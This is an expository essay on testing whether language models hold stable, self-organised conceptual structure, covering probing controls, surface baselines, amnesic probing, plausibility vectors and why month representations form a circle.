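# Do language models form stable, self-organised conceptual structure, and how can it be tested?

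## What the claim says and what could count against it

A large language model is a neural network, usually a transformer, that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next piece of text. Engineers choose the network's architecture and training procedure, but not how it arranges ideas such as dog, winter or honesty among its internal numbers. Researchers who examine those numbers find a good deal of structure. Whether that structure is stable, whether the model uses it, and whether it is more than a reflection of patterns in the training text are separate questions, and a measurement that settles one can leave the others unresolved.

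### From text to activations

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A lookup table turns each token into a list of numbers, thousands long in a large model, and the list then passes through a stack of layers. Two components work on it in each layer. The attention module brings in information from other positions in the text: at the word "bank" it can bring in the fact that "river" came earlier. The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, treats each position by itself, and much of the recall of facts seems to happen there. Neither component overwrites the list. Each computes an update and adds it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write the result at layer ℓ as

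$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{attention}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the token's initial list of numbers, and the sum covers everything the attention modules and MLPs have added so far. The formula leaves out a rescaling step. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and its value at one layer for one token is an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's activation into probabilities for the next token.

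A model computes its activations afresh for each text, while its weights, the numbers inside the attention modules and MLPs, stay fixed after training. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), a philosophical paper, locates learned knowledge in the weights and looks for states that refer to the world among the activations. The experiments on conceptual order also mostly examine activations.

### Directions, angles and components

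Suppose that activations had three numbers instead of thousands, and that four words came out like this at some layer:

| Word | Activation |
|---|---|
| dog | (3, 1, 4) |
| puppy | (7, 5, 4) |
| cat | (1, 3, 4) |
| kitten | (5, 7, 4) |

Going from dog to puppy adds (4, 4, 0), and so does going from cat to kitten. In this toy model, youth is a direction, a line in activation space along which animals get younger. We can measure youth in an activation by multiplying each of its numbers by the matching number in (1, 1, 0) and adding the results. Dog and cat each score 4, and puppy and kitten each score 12. Mathematicians call this operation a projection when the direction has length one, and using a different length only changes the scale.

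The first two of the three numbers both mix youth with species, so no single number represents youth. The same is true of real residual streams. Barez and colleagues explain that no operation in the network singles out the stream's individual axes, so a concept's direction can point anywhere. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that concepts in general are represented as directions. Its strong form covers all concepts, while its weak form covers only some. The survey finds good support for the weak form, along with a fair number of counterexamples, and treats the hypothesis as a useful approximation.

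Cosine similarity compares the directions of two activations and ignores their lengths. It is the projection of one onto the other after rescaling both to length one, so it runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (right angles) to −1 (opposite). Dog and puppy score 0.87, and dog and cat score 0.85. All four words look similar because their activations share a large common part. Subtracting the average of the four, (4, 4, 4), from each changes the score for dog and puppy to −0.6 and the score for dog and cat to 0.6. The activations are the same and both calculations are correct, but the choice of zero point reverses whether dog is more similar to puppy or to cat.

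Principal component analysis also begins by subtracting the average. It then finds the direction along which the points spread out most, then the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to the first, and so on. In the toy model, the first component lies along (1, 1, 0), accounts for 80% of the variance and separates young animals from adults. The second lies along (1, −1, 0), accounts for the other 20% and separates dogs from cats. The procedure finds these directions without being given the labels "age" and "species", which is a large part of its appeal. But it returns a first component for any set of points, even random ones, and a person has to interpret that component as age.

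### Pretraining and fine-tuning

Training sets the weights. In pretraining, the network starts with random weights and processes an enormous amount of text. At each token, an algorithm compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next, then adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more likely. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. If that text is a question, the model may answer it or write more questions, because the training text also includes lists of questions.

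Supervised fine-tuning continues the same procedure from the pretrained weights, using a much smaller set of chosen examples, typically dialogues in which an assistant answers a user. Developers usually add reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that people or other models prefer. The resulting chat model has the same architecture as its base model and starts from its weights, so the base model is the natural comparison for any structure in the chat model.

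### Conceptual, stable, self-organised

Barez and colleagues define a concept as a reusable unit of information that remains identifiable across contexts. A network could register a concept with an isolated detector, such as a quantity that rises whenever dogs come up, but conceptual structure requires more than a collection of detectors. In the toy model, the step from dog to puppy equals the step from cat to kitten, which is a relation among four activations. Adding the same step to the activation for sheep gives a prediction of the activation for lamb. Philosophers who hold structural theories of representation have a similar idea when they require that internal relations mirror relations among the things represented.

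Relations are also easier to compare across training runs. Two runs that differ only in their seed may produce the same arrangement of concepts in different orientations, like two copies of a map turned to different angles. The coordinates then differ, but the distances and angles between concepts match.

Order is *stable* if the same relations turn up across prompts, over the course of a conversation, in models trained from different seeds, and after fine-tuning. A structure may meet only some of these requirements. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that conversations are a harder test than one might expect. The team, at Google DeepMind, gave the chat model Gemma 3 27B-IT yes/no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and supplied each answer in turn. They fitted a simple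 classifier to the activations at the word "Yes" or "No" to find a direction that separated factual answers from non-factual ones. For each set of questions, they then computed a margin by subtracting the non-factual answer's score along this direction from the factual answer's score and summing the differences. A negative margin means that the non-factual answers scored higher in total than the factual ones, reversing the original order.

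A short prompt announcing "opposite day", with two worked examples, was enough to turn the margin negative, so the direction may only have tracked which answer the situation called for. To get a direction that ignored the trick, the team refitted it with opposite-day examples in the training data. They then replayed two longer conversations to the model, one in which an AI discusses its own consciousness and one in which an AI ends up describing itself as a god. The margin on generic science questions stayed roughly the same, but on questions about the conversation's topic, right and wrong answers changed sides again. The margin also swung back and forth with the speaker in a script where two models argued for and against their own consciousness. It moved much less with science-fiction stories that were plainly fiction. The effect was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma and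 nearly absent in the 4-billion one.

Anyone who claims stability has to specify what stays fixed. Because basic science facts kept their places, this result could be described as a stable axis with some statements moving along it. Lampinen and colleagues give more weight to the possibility that a direction's meaning depends on context, and they suspect that the activations follow whatever role the model is playing. They tried only a few conversations. They also measured activations after the answer was already in place, so they could not directly check whether the model relies on this direction when it answers.

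*Self-organised* is the least clear of the three words. In a weak sense it means only that nobody labelled the structure or designed it in, which is true of nearly everything a network learns. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, explain why the word suggests more. In physics and chemistry, self-organised order comes "for free". Quartz, for example, produces a voltage when squeezed, though nothing designed, trained or selected its atoms to do so. They call such cases "knowledge-out". Language models are "knowledge-in" systems, because training adjusts every component to fit text that people had already structured, so order inside the model may just come from the text. Krakauer and colleagues do not rule out emergence in such systems, but they do not accept good performance alone as evidence of it. They ask for evidence of a new, coarser internal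 organisation that compresses the details and still predicts what the system will do.

Two stronger senses can be tested. In the first, simple statistics of the text, such as which words occur near which, fail to predict the structure. In the second, the structure is absent from the model before fine-tuning. A structure can easily meet one of these conditions without the other. If someone fine-tunes a model on dialogues in which two characters always appear together, the activations for the two may well move closer. That structure would be new, but co-occurrence counts would have predicted it. A chat model can also inherit structure from its base model that no such count predicts, in which case the dialogues did not produce it. The ambitious claim, that training on dialogue led a model to organise its concepts in a new way, requires structure that meets both conditions.

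### Four explanations of the same order

The method used to measure a model may produce the pattern that looks like conceptual structure. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and, using the standard analysis of the time, found apparent brain activity related to the emotions in the pictures. The paper reports a similar test on BERT, an early transformer, with random weights and 300 sentences from film reviews as input. Although this network had learned nothing, several principal components of its activations correlated with whether a review was favourable, at the usual 5% significance level. A simple probe (a classifier that predicts a property from activations) also scored above chance. The correlations disappear after a standard correction for running many tests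 at once. Effects that are well above chance but no larger than those in a random network are more troublesome.

With that possibility included, any observed order has four candidate explanations, and several may be partly right at once:

- The measuring tool produced the order; running the identical analysis on a random network or on shuffled labels shows how much of it appears when there is nothing to find.
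- Simple statistics of the text account for it; an attempt to rebuild the structure from word counts and co-occurrences alone shows what is left over.
- The model inherited it from pretraining; the same measurement on the base model settles this.
- Fine-tuning created new organisation; the order should then recur over several fine-tuning runs with different seeds, fail to appear after equal training on comparison text, and change the output in a predictable way when researchers alter it.

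Some of these checks take little compute. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that twenty randomised comparisons are enough to make a p-value below 0.05 possible, since the smallest p-value possible with *B* comparisons is 1/(*B*+1).

Text statistics might explain even a model's internal direction for truth. True statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. Lampinen and colleagues cite controlled experiments on synthetic data by Ravfogel and others, who argue that this regularity alone can produce such a direction. A model trained only on text has nothing else to learn from, so in some sense all of its structure reflects statistics of the text. The argument therefore depends on which statistics count as "simple", and researchers need to specify this in advance. Otherwise, a determined sceptic can always find a more complex statistic that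 fits.

Ruling out the other three explanations does not establish new organisation, either. Several incompatible accounts often fit the same activations equally well, so a pattern that survives every control may still have more than one explanation.

### Where content and statistics disagree

A remaining philosophical worry is that a model's internal order could be stable and elaborate but concern only how words are distributed. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three conditions for saying that activations represent a property: they must carry information about it, the model must use that information in its task, and it must be possible for them to misrepresent the property. The last condition responds to an old puzzle about why a state set off by both dogs and badly lit horses would represent dogs, rather than dogs-or-badly-lit-horses.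 *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) looks for part of the answer in how later stages of processing use the state, as well as in what causes it. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the condition, arguing that misrepresentation has no explanatory role of its own.

Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, turns the worry into a testable criterion. A statistical encoding is tuned to regularities in the training text. A representation of content, in Wu's strict sense, guides processing by what it is about, so it should keep working where content and text statistics diverge. Wu offers this as a diagnostic expectation, not a strict requirement. The evidence Wu cites of language models falling short is mostly from 2023 and 2024 and reveals little about current models, but the criterion does not depend on it. Applying the criterion requires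 test sentences in which content and text statistics diverge. For example, "The dentist juggled the lemons" describes a possible event in words that rarely occur together, while "The teeth brushed the dentist" describes an impossible event in words that often do. If a model represents what can happen, its activations should group the first sentence with other possible events, despite its unusual combination of words.

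## Probing a model for plausible and impossible events

Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, gave eleven language models sentences describing four kinds of event and examined the models' activations. Chilling a drink with ice is probable. Chilling it with snow is improbable, meaning that it can happen but rarely does. Chilling it with fire is impossible because it breaks a law of nature, and chilling it with yesterday is inconceivable because the sentence makes no sense in any world.

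Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Shades of Zero*, had already written sentences for all four categories and tested them on people. Participants told the categories apart but rated impossible and inconceivable events as equally unlikely, both close to zero, so the categories differ in more than likelihood. The sentences within each set are nearly identical. For example, someone bakes a cake inside a freezer in one sentence and inside a sigh in another.

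### From pairs of sentences to a direction

The method resembles the step from dog to puppy in the toy model. Lepori and colleagues ran the two sentences of a pair through a model separately and recorded each activation at the final full stop, where attention has had the chance to bring in information from the whole sentence. Subtracting one activation from the other gives the step between two categories for that pair. Averaging the steps over *n* pairs cancels much of what is peculiar to cakes or drinks:

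$$\bar{v} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(r_i^{+} - r_i^{-}\right)$$

Here $r^+$ is the activation for a sentence from one category, say probable, and $r^-$ is the activation for its partner from another, say impossible. To sort a new pair, the team projected both activations onto $\bar{v}$ and labelled the higher-scoring sentence probable. They computed a separate vector for each of the six pairs of categories. For each vector, they chose the layer that gave the best results on sentence pairs left out of the averaging.

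The next test used the vectors to sort pairs from three other collections. One includes biological impossibilities, such as a person about to be born with two wings, whereas the impossible sentences used to derive the vectors all break laws of physics. The other two include a new type of nonsense, such as laptops buying teachers.

In models with at least 2 billion parameters (weights), the vectors matched or beat every alternative the team tried. Brown University's *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?* (2026), a press account of the study, reports roughly 85% accuracy even for the closest categories, such as improbable and impossible. Each test is a choice between two sentences, so guessing would score 50%. The 85% therefore doesn't measure how often a model's activations would correctly label a single sentence as impossible.

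The university also says that these vectors appear in models above 2 billion parameters, but the paper's results show a more gradual change. Smaller models already separate inconceivable sentences from the rest, though their vectors carry over poorly to new collections. As models grow, they next distinguish probable sentences from impossible ones, then probable from improbable, and finally improbable from impossible. The distinctions appear in the same order across the layers of a single model and during the training of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2. The exact threshold is somewhat uncertain because four of the six models below it are versions of GPT-2, which dates from 2019, and they may differ from the larger models in more than size.

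People do not always agree about what is possible, and the vectors reflect some of that disagreement. For each sentence, the team took its scores on three of the vectors and fitted a logistic regression, a simple formula that turns a few numbers into probabilities, to predict what share of people would choose each category. The regression never saw the human answers for the sentence it was predicting. For comparison, the team fitted another regression to the probability that the language model gives the sentence as a piece of text. These are some of the results for Gemma-2-9B, beginning with the share of people who called the event possible:

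| Someone is about to… | People | Predicted from vectors | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 100% | 99% | 70% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| stay awake for five hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| stay awake for five days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for five years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

Lepori and colleagues picked these rows as illustrations, but the vectors also gave the better fit across three whole datasets, including on how divided people were. The percentages, such as 67% possible for staying awake for five days, come from the regression trained on human answers to the other sentences, not directly from the language model.

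### What a probe can learn by itself

The averaged vector is a very simple relative of the linear probe. To train an ordinary linear probe, a researcher runs many labelled sentences through a model, keeps the model's weights fixed and saves an activation *h* for each sentence. The probe has one weight for every number in the activation, plus a constant *b*, and it computes

$$P(\text{possible}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

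where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. An algorithm adjusts *w* and *b* until the probabilities fit the labels as well as they can. The researcher then measures accuracy on sentences that played no part in the fitting.

Testing a probe on new sentences is essential. If each activation has 2,000 numbers, a linear probe can almost always fit any labelling of 2,000 training sentences, even one chosen by coin flips. But this test is not sufficient, because new sentences reuse old words. A probe for nouns and verbs might label "dog" correctly only because "dog" was labelled a noun in the training data. It could do this even if the activation encoded only the word's identity and nothing about grammar.

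Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how far a probe can get in this way. Their real task was to label each word in a text with one of 45 parts of speech. The control task works as follows:

1. List every distinct word in the texts.
2. Draw one of the 45 tags at random for each word, with common tags coming up more often. "Dog" might become an adverb.
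3. Give every occurrence of the word that same tag, whatever the sentence.
4. Train the same kind of probe on the same activations, using the random tags.
5. Test it on new sentences.

The random tags have no connection with grammar, so the probe can only succeed by memorising which word has which tag. Hewitt and Liang then compute

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{task accuracy} - \text{control accuracy}$$

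Suppose two probes are tested on 200 words, 20 of which never occurred in the training sentences. Probe A gets 190 real tags right (95%) and probe B gets 192 (96%). On the random tags, A gets 110 right (55%) and B gets 176 (88%). The random tags of the 20 new words can only be guessed, so a perfect memoriser would get 180 right, plus a few lucky guesses. Probe B has therefore memorised nearly the whole list. Selectivity, which is accuracy on the real tags minus accuracy on the random tags, is 40 points for A and 8 for B, so A's success on the real task is better evidence about the activations, despite its slightly lower score.

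The actual results were close to this. Hewitt and Liang probed the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model that predates most transformers. Besides a linear probe, they trained small neural networks with a hidden layer, an intermediate step that lets a probe combine its inputs in more complicated ways.

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
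| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe gains a tenth of a point on the real task and more than twenty on the meaningless one. Even the linear probe memorises a great deal. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. A linear probe is slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on its first, but its selectivity is higher, at 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identities are easier to read off from the first layer, and that the probe uses this.

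The plausibility study ran no control task. A suitable one could flip a coin for each training pair to decide which sentence counts as probable, then recompute the vector and repeat the test. The team did test random directions, with the same search for the best layer, and these performed worse than the difference vectors, so the search alone did not produce the accuracy. The missing control task is probably not a serious gap, because an average of differences can memorise far less than a fitted probe, and memorising that "freezer" went with "impossible" would help little with a sentence about wings.

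### The case for stronger probes

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, think control tasks are badly constructed. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, and a tagger has to use the sentence to decide which. In a control task, "love" always has the same tag, so a lookup table is the best possible solution and the task no longer resembles language. They also question penalising probes for memorising. People who know a language have memorised its words, so it seems odd to prefer probes that memorise badly.

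Pimentel and colleagues' main argument is that a model's activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence that produced them. Two different sentences almost never produce exactly the same activations, so in principle one could work backwards from the activations to the sentence. A strong enough probe with enough examples will therefore recover anything that can be computed from the text, and researchers will learn something about English from its success but nothing about the model. On this view, there is no difference between a probe that reads the answer in the activations and one that learns the task. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers who want to measure information should always use the most accurate probe available.

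In place of a control task they propose a *control function*, *c*, which strips something from the activation before the probe sees it. Theirs replace each activation with a fixed vector for the word, so that the context disappears. The quantity of interest is the gain:

$$\text{gain} = H(T \mid c(R)) - H(T \mid R)$$

*H* is the uncertainty, in bits, that remains about the tag *T* after seeing either the stripped version $c(R)$ or the full activation *R*. For English parts of speech, the initial uncertainty is 3.61 bits. Fixed word vectors reduce it to 0.39 and activations from multilingual BERT reduce it to 0.23, so the gain from context is 0.16 bits, or about 4% of the initial uncertainty. The gain was positive in only five of eleven languages. In theory it can never be negative, but the measured gain in Basque was −0.06 because the probe, with limited data, extracted less information from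 the full activations than from the fixed word vectors.

This awkward result points to a gap in the information argument, which ignores how easily information can be extracted. Pimentel and colleagues end by urging the field to study ease of extraction, but they do not define it. It matters more than total information when testing for conceptual structure. The claim about plausibility is that one direction separates possible from impossible events across many topics, and the raw text has no such direction, so using a linear probe is part of the hypothesis.

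Selectivity needs careful interpretation because accuracy on a control task depends on the model as well as on the probe's own capacity. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) ran the same control task on GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. A linear probe's control accuracy fell from 49% on GPT-2 to 36% on the copy, and a larger probe's fell from 70% to 46%.

### What the words alone give away

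A control task detects a probe that memorises arbitrary labels, but not one that exploits real but shallow differences between two sets of sentences. If the impossible sentences happen to be longer, or mention fire more often, a probe can separate them even if the model doesn't represent possibility. Researchers can address this with a surface baseline, which is the best classifier they can build using only words, length and format, without the model's own computations.

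*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026), a preprint on detecting whether a model saw test questions during training, specifies such a baseline. It uses short runs of characters, the number of words, the average word length, the proportions of digits and punctuation, and the average of the word vectors before any layer has processed them. Braun explains that the baseline is needed because some popular benchmarks for this problem compared text from before and after a certain date, and a classifier with no access to the model could separate the two by topic and style.

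Subtracting the baseline's accuracy from the probe's can mislead. In Braun's simulations with no effect to detect, a test based on this difference gave a false positive 3% of the time when the baseline had 96 features and 99% of the time when it had 1,200. The number of examples was fixed, so the larger baseline was harder to fit and scored lower, which made the probe look better. A fair comparison needs a baseline that is about as easy to train as the probe.

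Lepori and colleagues report no classifier of this kind, but they designed some of their test pairs to serve the same purpose. In one collection, the two sentences in each pair contain the same words: "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". Any method that ignores word order must score 50% on these. In another collection, the words in the nonsensical sentence fit together better. For example, scientific research funded by a microscope is inconceivable and research funded by a traveller is only improbable, but "microscope" goes better with "research".

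Simpler methods fail on these pairs. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025), found that under certain conditions models including Llama 3 and Gemma 2 do worse than chance when judged by sentence probability. The models assign too much probability to a car getting a parking ticket from a brake, because brakes are closely related to cars. In the plausibility study, sentence probability handled the reordered words but failed on the misleading vocabulary, while a principal component of ordinary text handled the vocabulary but failed on the reordering. Only the difference vectors handled both, which is the sort of result Wu's criterion requires.

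However, this result only concerns nonsense, because both collections of tricky pairs contrast inconceivable sentences with probable or improbable ones, and neither contains impossible sentences. The hardest distinction, between improbable and impossible, was tested on only one new collection, which had no adversarial pairs. The vector for that distinction is also the hardest to interpret. Its scores correlate with people's ratings of likelihood, but also with how grammatical a sentence is, how much sense it makes and how easy it is to picture. Moving from physics to biology removes cues specific to one set of sentences, but it would not remove a general cue that the words fit together badly. A surface classifier trained and tested on the same collections would help to show how much of the 85% that general cue explains.

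### Readable but perhaps unused

Even a direction that passes all these tests may have no effect on the model's output. Information can stay in the residual stream through many layers, where a probe would find it, without any later component using it. The direction would then meet Harding's first condition, that activations carry information about a property, but not the second, that the model uses that information.

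In 2021, Elazar and others made an early attempt to test whether a model uses a property that a probe can detect, with a method called amnesic probing. The researcher first uses an ordinary probe to check that the property can be found in the model's activations. The researcher then removes the property, confirms that a new probe fails to find it, and runs the model on its usual task of predicting words. If the predictions get worse, the model may have been relying on that property.

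In the toy model, the direction of youth was (1, 1, 0). Subtracting each activation's projection onto it turns both dog, (3, 1, 4), and puppy, (7, 5, 4), into (1, −1, 4), while cat and kitten both become (−1, 1, 4). This removes age and leaves species intact. Real properties can seldom be removed so cleanly. The original method trained a probe, deleted the direction it had found, trained another on what was left, and continued until no linear probe worked, which can mean deleting many directions along with any other information they carry. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared this procedure on BERT with two others. One removes only the directions between category averages, and the other makes the smallest change that stops every linear probe from working. All three made probes fail, but the original procedure disturbed the model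 much more, so some of the damage it causes may be unrelated to the property under test. If removal caused no damage, that result would also be ambiguous, since the model could keep a second copy of the information in a form that linear probes miss.

Lepori and colleagues dropped individual vectors from the regression that predicts human answers to test whether the regression needs them, but they did not remove the directions from any model. Their evidence that models use these directions comes from a preliminary steering experiment. Adding a vector to the activations of two small models often made their sentences stranger in the intended way, such as using a cloud instead of a fence to protect a garden. They compared this only with leaving the model alone, so adding a random vector of equal size might also produce odd sentences. The removal experiment would be easy to add. With two categories,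 the gentler method deletes the direction between their averages, which for matched pairs is the vector the team had already computed. If the model relies on that direction, deleting it should make "fire" a more likely ending for "Someone chilled a drink using" and leave unrelated predictions almost unchanged.

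## Why the months form a circle

A single direction can rank events from impossible to probable, but the months need at least two directions, because December is as close to January as to November. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B both arrange the months in calendar order around a circle. The days of the week also form a circle. Historical years lie along a curved line. Gurnee and Tegmark used linear probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from Llama-2's activations.

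Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace all of these shapes to one regularity in text. How often two months appear near each other, adjusted for how common each word is, depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. With that adjustment, January appears near February about as often as November appears near December. The same holds for years and the time between them, and for places and the distance between them.

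### Counting which words occur together

The theory starts from word embeddings, which are simpler than transformers. A word embedding is a fixed list of numbers for a word, the same wherever the word occurs. Algorithms such as word2vec learn these lists only from which words occur near which. Let $P_i$ be how often word *i* occurs and $P_{ij}$ how often words *i* and *j* occur close together, both as probabilities. If the two words had nothing to do with each other, $P_{ij}$ would equal $P_iP_j$. Karkada and colleagues measure the departure from this with a normalised co-occurrence matrix:

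$$M^\star_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)}$$

The top of the fraction is the excess over chance, and the bottom is the average of the observed and chance values. If two words occur together three times as often as chance, the entry is 2 × (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 1. An older measure, pointwise mutual information, is the logarithm of $P_{ij}/(P_iP_j)$, which gives 1.10 for the same pair. The two measures are close unless the association is very strong or very weak. For words that never occur together, $M^\star$ is −2, whereas the logarithm goes to minus infinity, which is awkward to work with.

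Earlier work by Karkada and others showed that word2vec approximately fits its embeddings so that multiplying two words' embeddings number by number and adding the results gives their entry in this matrix, $M^\star$. The match cannot be exact because the embeddings have far fewer dimensions than there are words. The closest match keeps only the matrix's top eigenvectors.

An eigenvector here is a list of scores, one per word. Multiplying the matrix by this list replaces each word's score with a sum of all the words' scores, weighted by that word's row in the matrix. For an eigenvector, this only multiplies the whole list by a single number, the eigenvalue. Eigenvectors with large eigenvalues account for most of the matrix. If $\phi_{i\mu}$ is word *i*'s score in the μth eigenvector, scaled to length one, and $\lambda_\mu$ is the eigenvalue, then the word's coordinate in dimension μ is $\sqrt{\lambda_\mu}\,\phi_{i\mu}$.

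### Why distance produces waves

Four seasons are enough to see how a circle comes out of this. Suppose that the matrix had these invented entries:

| | winter | spring | summer | autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| winter | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| spring | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| summer | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| autumn | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

Each entry depends only on how many steps separate two seasons, so each row is the row above shifted along by one place. Multiplying the matrix by the scores (1, 0, −1, 0) gives winter a new score of 1×1 + 0.5×0 + 0×(−1) + 0.5×0 = 1 and spring a new score of 0.5×1 + 1×0 + 0.5×(−1) + 0×0 = 0. Summer gets −1 and autumn 0, so the list is unchanged and its eigenvalue is 1. The list (0, 1, 0, −1) also has eigenvalue 1. The constant list (1, 1, 1, 1) has eigenvalue 2. The list (1, −1, 1, −1) has eigenvalue 0, so it contributes nothing to the matrix.

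The constant list gives every season the same coordinate, which principal component analysis removes when it subtracts the average. The other two lists, scaled to length one, place the seasons in order around a circle, with winter at (0.71, 0), spring at (0, 0.71), summer at (−0.71, 0) and autumn at (0, −0.71).

The two lists are a cosine wave and a sine wave, read off four times a year. Waves work for twelve months as well. Give month *m* the score cos(2π*km*/12), a wave that completes *k* cycles a year. The months *d* steps before and after *m* have equal weight in the matrix, and their scores add up to

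$$\cos\frac{2\pi k(m-d)}{12} + \cos\frac{2\pi k(m+d)}{12} = 2\cos\frac{2\pi kd}{12}\,\cos\frac{2\pi km}{12}$$

The right-hand side is month *m*'s score times a number that is the same for every month. This is true at every distance *d*, so the result is the same wave, rescaled. A sine wave with the same number of cycles is rescaled by the same amount, and plotting the two waves against each other gives a circle. The only fact about months that the argument uses is that their co-occurrence depends on distance around the year.

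Co-occurrence in real text falls off roughly exponentially with distance, which makes the slowest waves the strongest. If co-occurrence above chance shrank by a factor of *e* (about 2.7) for every three months of separation, the twice-a-year wave would have a little under 60% of the amplitude of the once-a-year wave. In a three-dimensional plot, the second wave bends the circle into a saddle, which several researchers have compared to a Pringle.

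The sequence of historical years has two ends, so its waves do not complete a whole number of cycles, and the top two components trace an open curve. For places, the waves spread over a map. In both cases, a linear probe can recover the date or the coordinates by adding waves together, and each extra wave makes it more accurate. Gurnee and Tegmark's probes could therefore succeed on any system that had learned these co-occurrence statistics.

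### Predictions against measurements

Karkada and colleagues tested the theory on 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia, using the 25,000 most frequent words. The matrix for months came close to the shifted-row pattern, and the months formed a circle. The curves for historical years also followed the predictions, except for kinks around the two world wars. The theory assumes that co-occurrence depends only on the time between dates. Wikipedia has so many articles about the war years that this assumption fails there, so some distortion would be expected.

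The team calculated these embeddings directly from the eigenvectors of $M^\star$, without training word2vec. The Wikipedia comparison therefore tests whether real text is regular enough, but provides little evidence about training. Gemma 2 2B, a 2-billion-parameter language model, gives a more independent test because it wasn't built from a co-occurrence matrix. Its activations for months, years and US states have similar shapes.

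Most of this evidence consists of plots that look alike. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) measured the agreement for months in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, using a smaller sample of Wikipedia. After they rotated the predictions to align with the embeddings, the average cosine similarity between each month's predicted and measured position was 0.96, compared with 0.35 when the month labels were shuffled.

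### Removing every pair of months

When Karkada and colleagues deleted the month-to-month counts, the months still formed a circle in the right order, so the circle is not just a copy of those counts. They set $P_{ij}$ to $P_iP_j$ for every pair of months, as if months only ever occurred together by chance, and recalculated the embeddings for the 25,000 words, using 1,000 dimensions. They left May out when finding the components, because "may" is also a verb. Multiplying the new month embeddings together also gave values close to the deleted entries.

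The information had to come from other words. To see how, suppose that the table of seasons is lost but these entries survive:

| | ski | blossom | beach | harvest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| winter | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| spring | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| summer | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| autumn | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

Multiplying the winter and spring rows entry by entry and adding the results gives 1. Winter and autumn also give 1, while winter and summer give 0.5. These values reflect the order of the seasons, although no season ever occurred near another.

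Karkada and colleagues describe the general case with a latent variable, meaning a quantity that the text never states but that affects which words appear. Here it is the time of year, *t*. Each seasonal word *i* has a peak time $t_i$, and its frequency rises and falls around that peak:

$$P(i \mid t) = P(i)\,[1 + g(t - t_i)]$$

where *g* is a bump centred on zero. Averaging over the year gives

$$P_{ij} = P_iP_j\,[1 + K(t_i - t_j)]$$

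where *K* measures how much the two words' seasons overlap. The dependence on distance was an assumption in the first version of the theory, and here it follows from the fact that people write about particular times of year.

The model also explains why the deletion, which changed only 144 of 625 million entries, did so little damage. The eigenvalue of the seasonal pattern grows with the number of seasonal words, so altering a few entries barely changes the pattern. Limiting the embeddings to 1,000 dimensions also reduces the damage, because they then have room only for patterns that many words share. In the simplest version of the theory, embeddings with as many dimensions as words would reproduce the deleted entries as zeros.

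In a further test, the team kept only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, again without any month-to-month counts, and the months again formed a circle. When the number words from "one" to "seventeen" replaced the seasonal words, the months came out in the wrong order. The choice of seasonal words favoured a circle, because the team selected words whose association with the months rises and falls once over the calendar. But the test on the full vocabulary involved no such selection, and in a separate comparison randomly chosen helper words also reduced the error, though more slowly.

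Analogies are robust in the same way. Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" still leads to "queen" after every pair of words in the analogy is removed from the corpus. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) explains this with a model that uses yes-or-no attributes, such as male or female, instead of a continuous time of year.

Simple statistics of the text account for the circular order of the months, so the circle cannot be self-organised in the stronger sense, which requires order that such statistics fail to predict. But the circle summarises weak regularities spread over thousands of words rather than copying any one set of counts, and it can restore statistics that were missing from the input. This is at least close to the coarse organisation that Krakauer and colleagues ask for, although the regularity it compresses came from human writers.

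The ablation also means that anyone claiming fine-tuning created new structure has to check how the concepts co-occur with the rest of the vocabulary, not only whether they appear together in the fine-tuning text. Two characters who never share a dialogue but talk about the same things could end up with similar representations, for the same reason that winter ended up next to spring.

### Chords and stars

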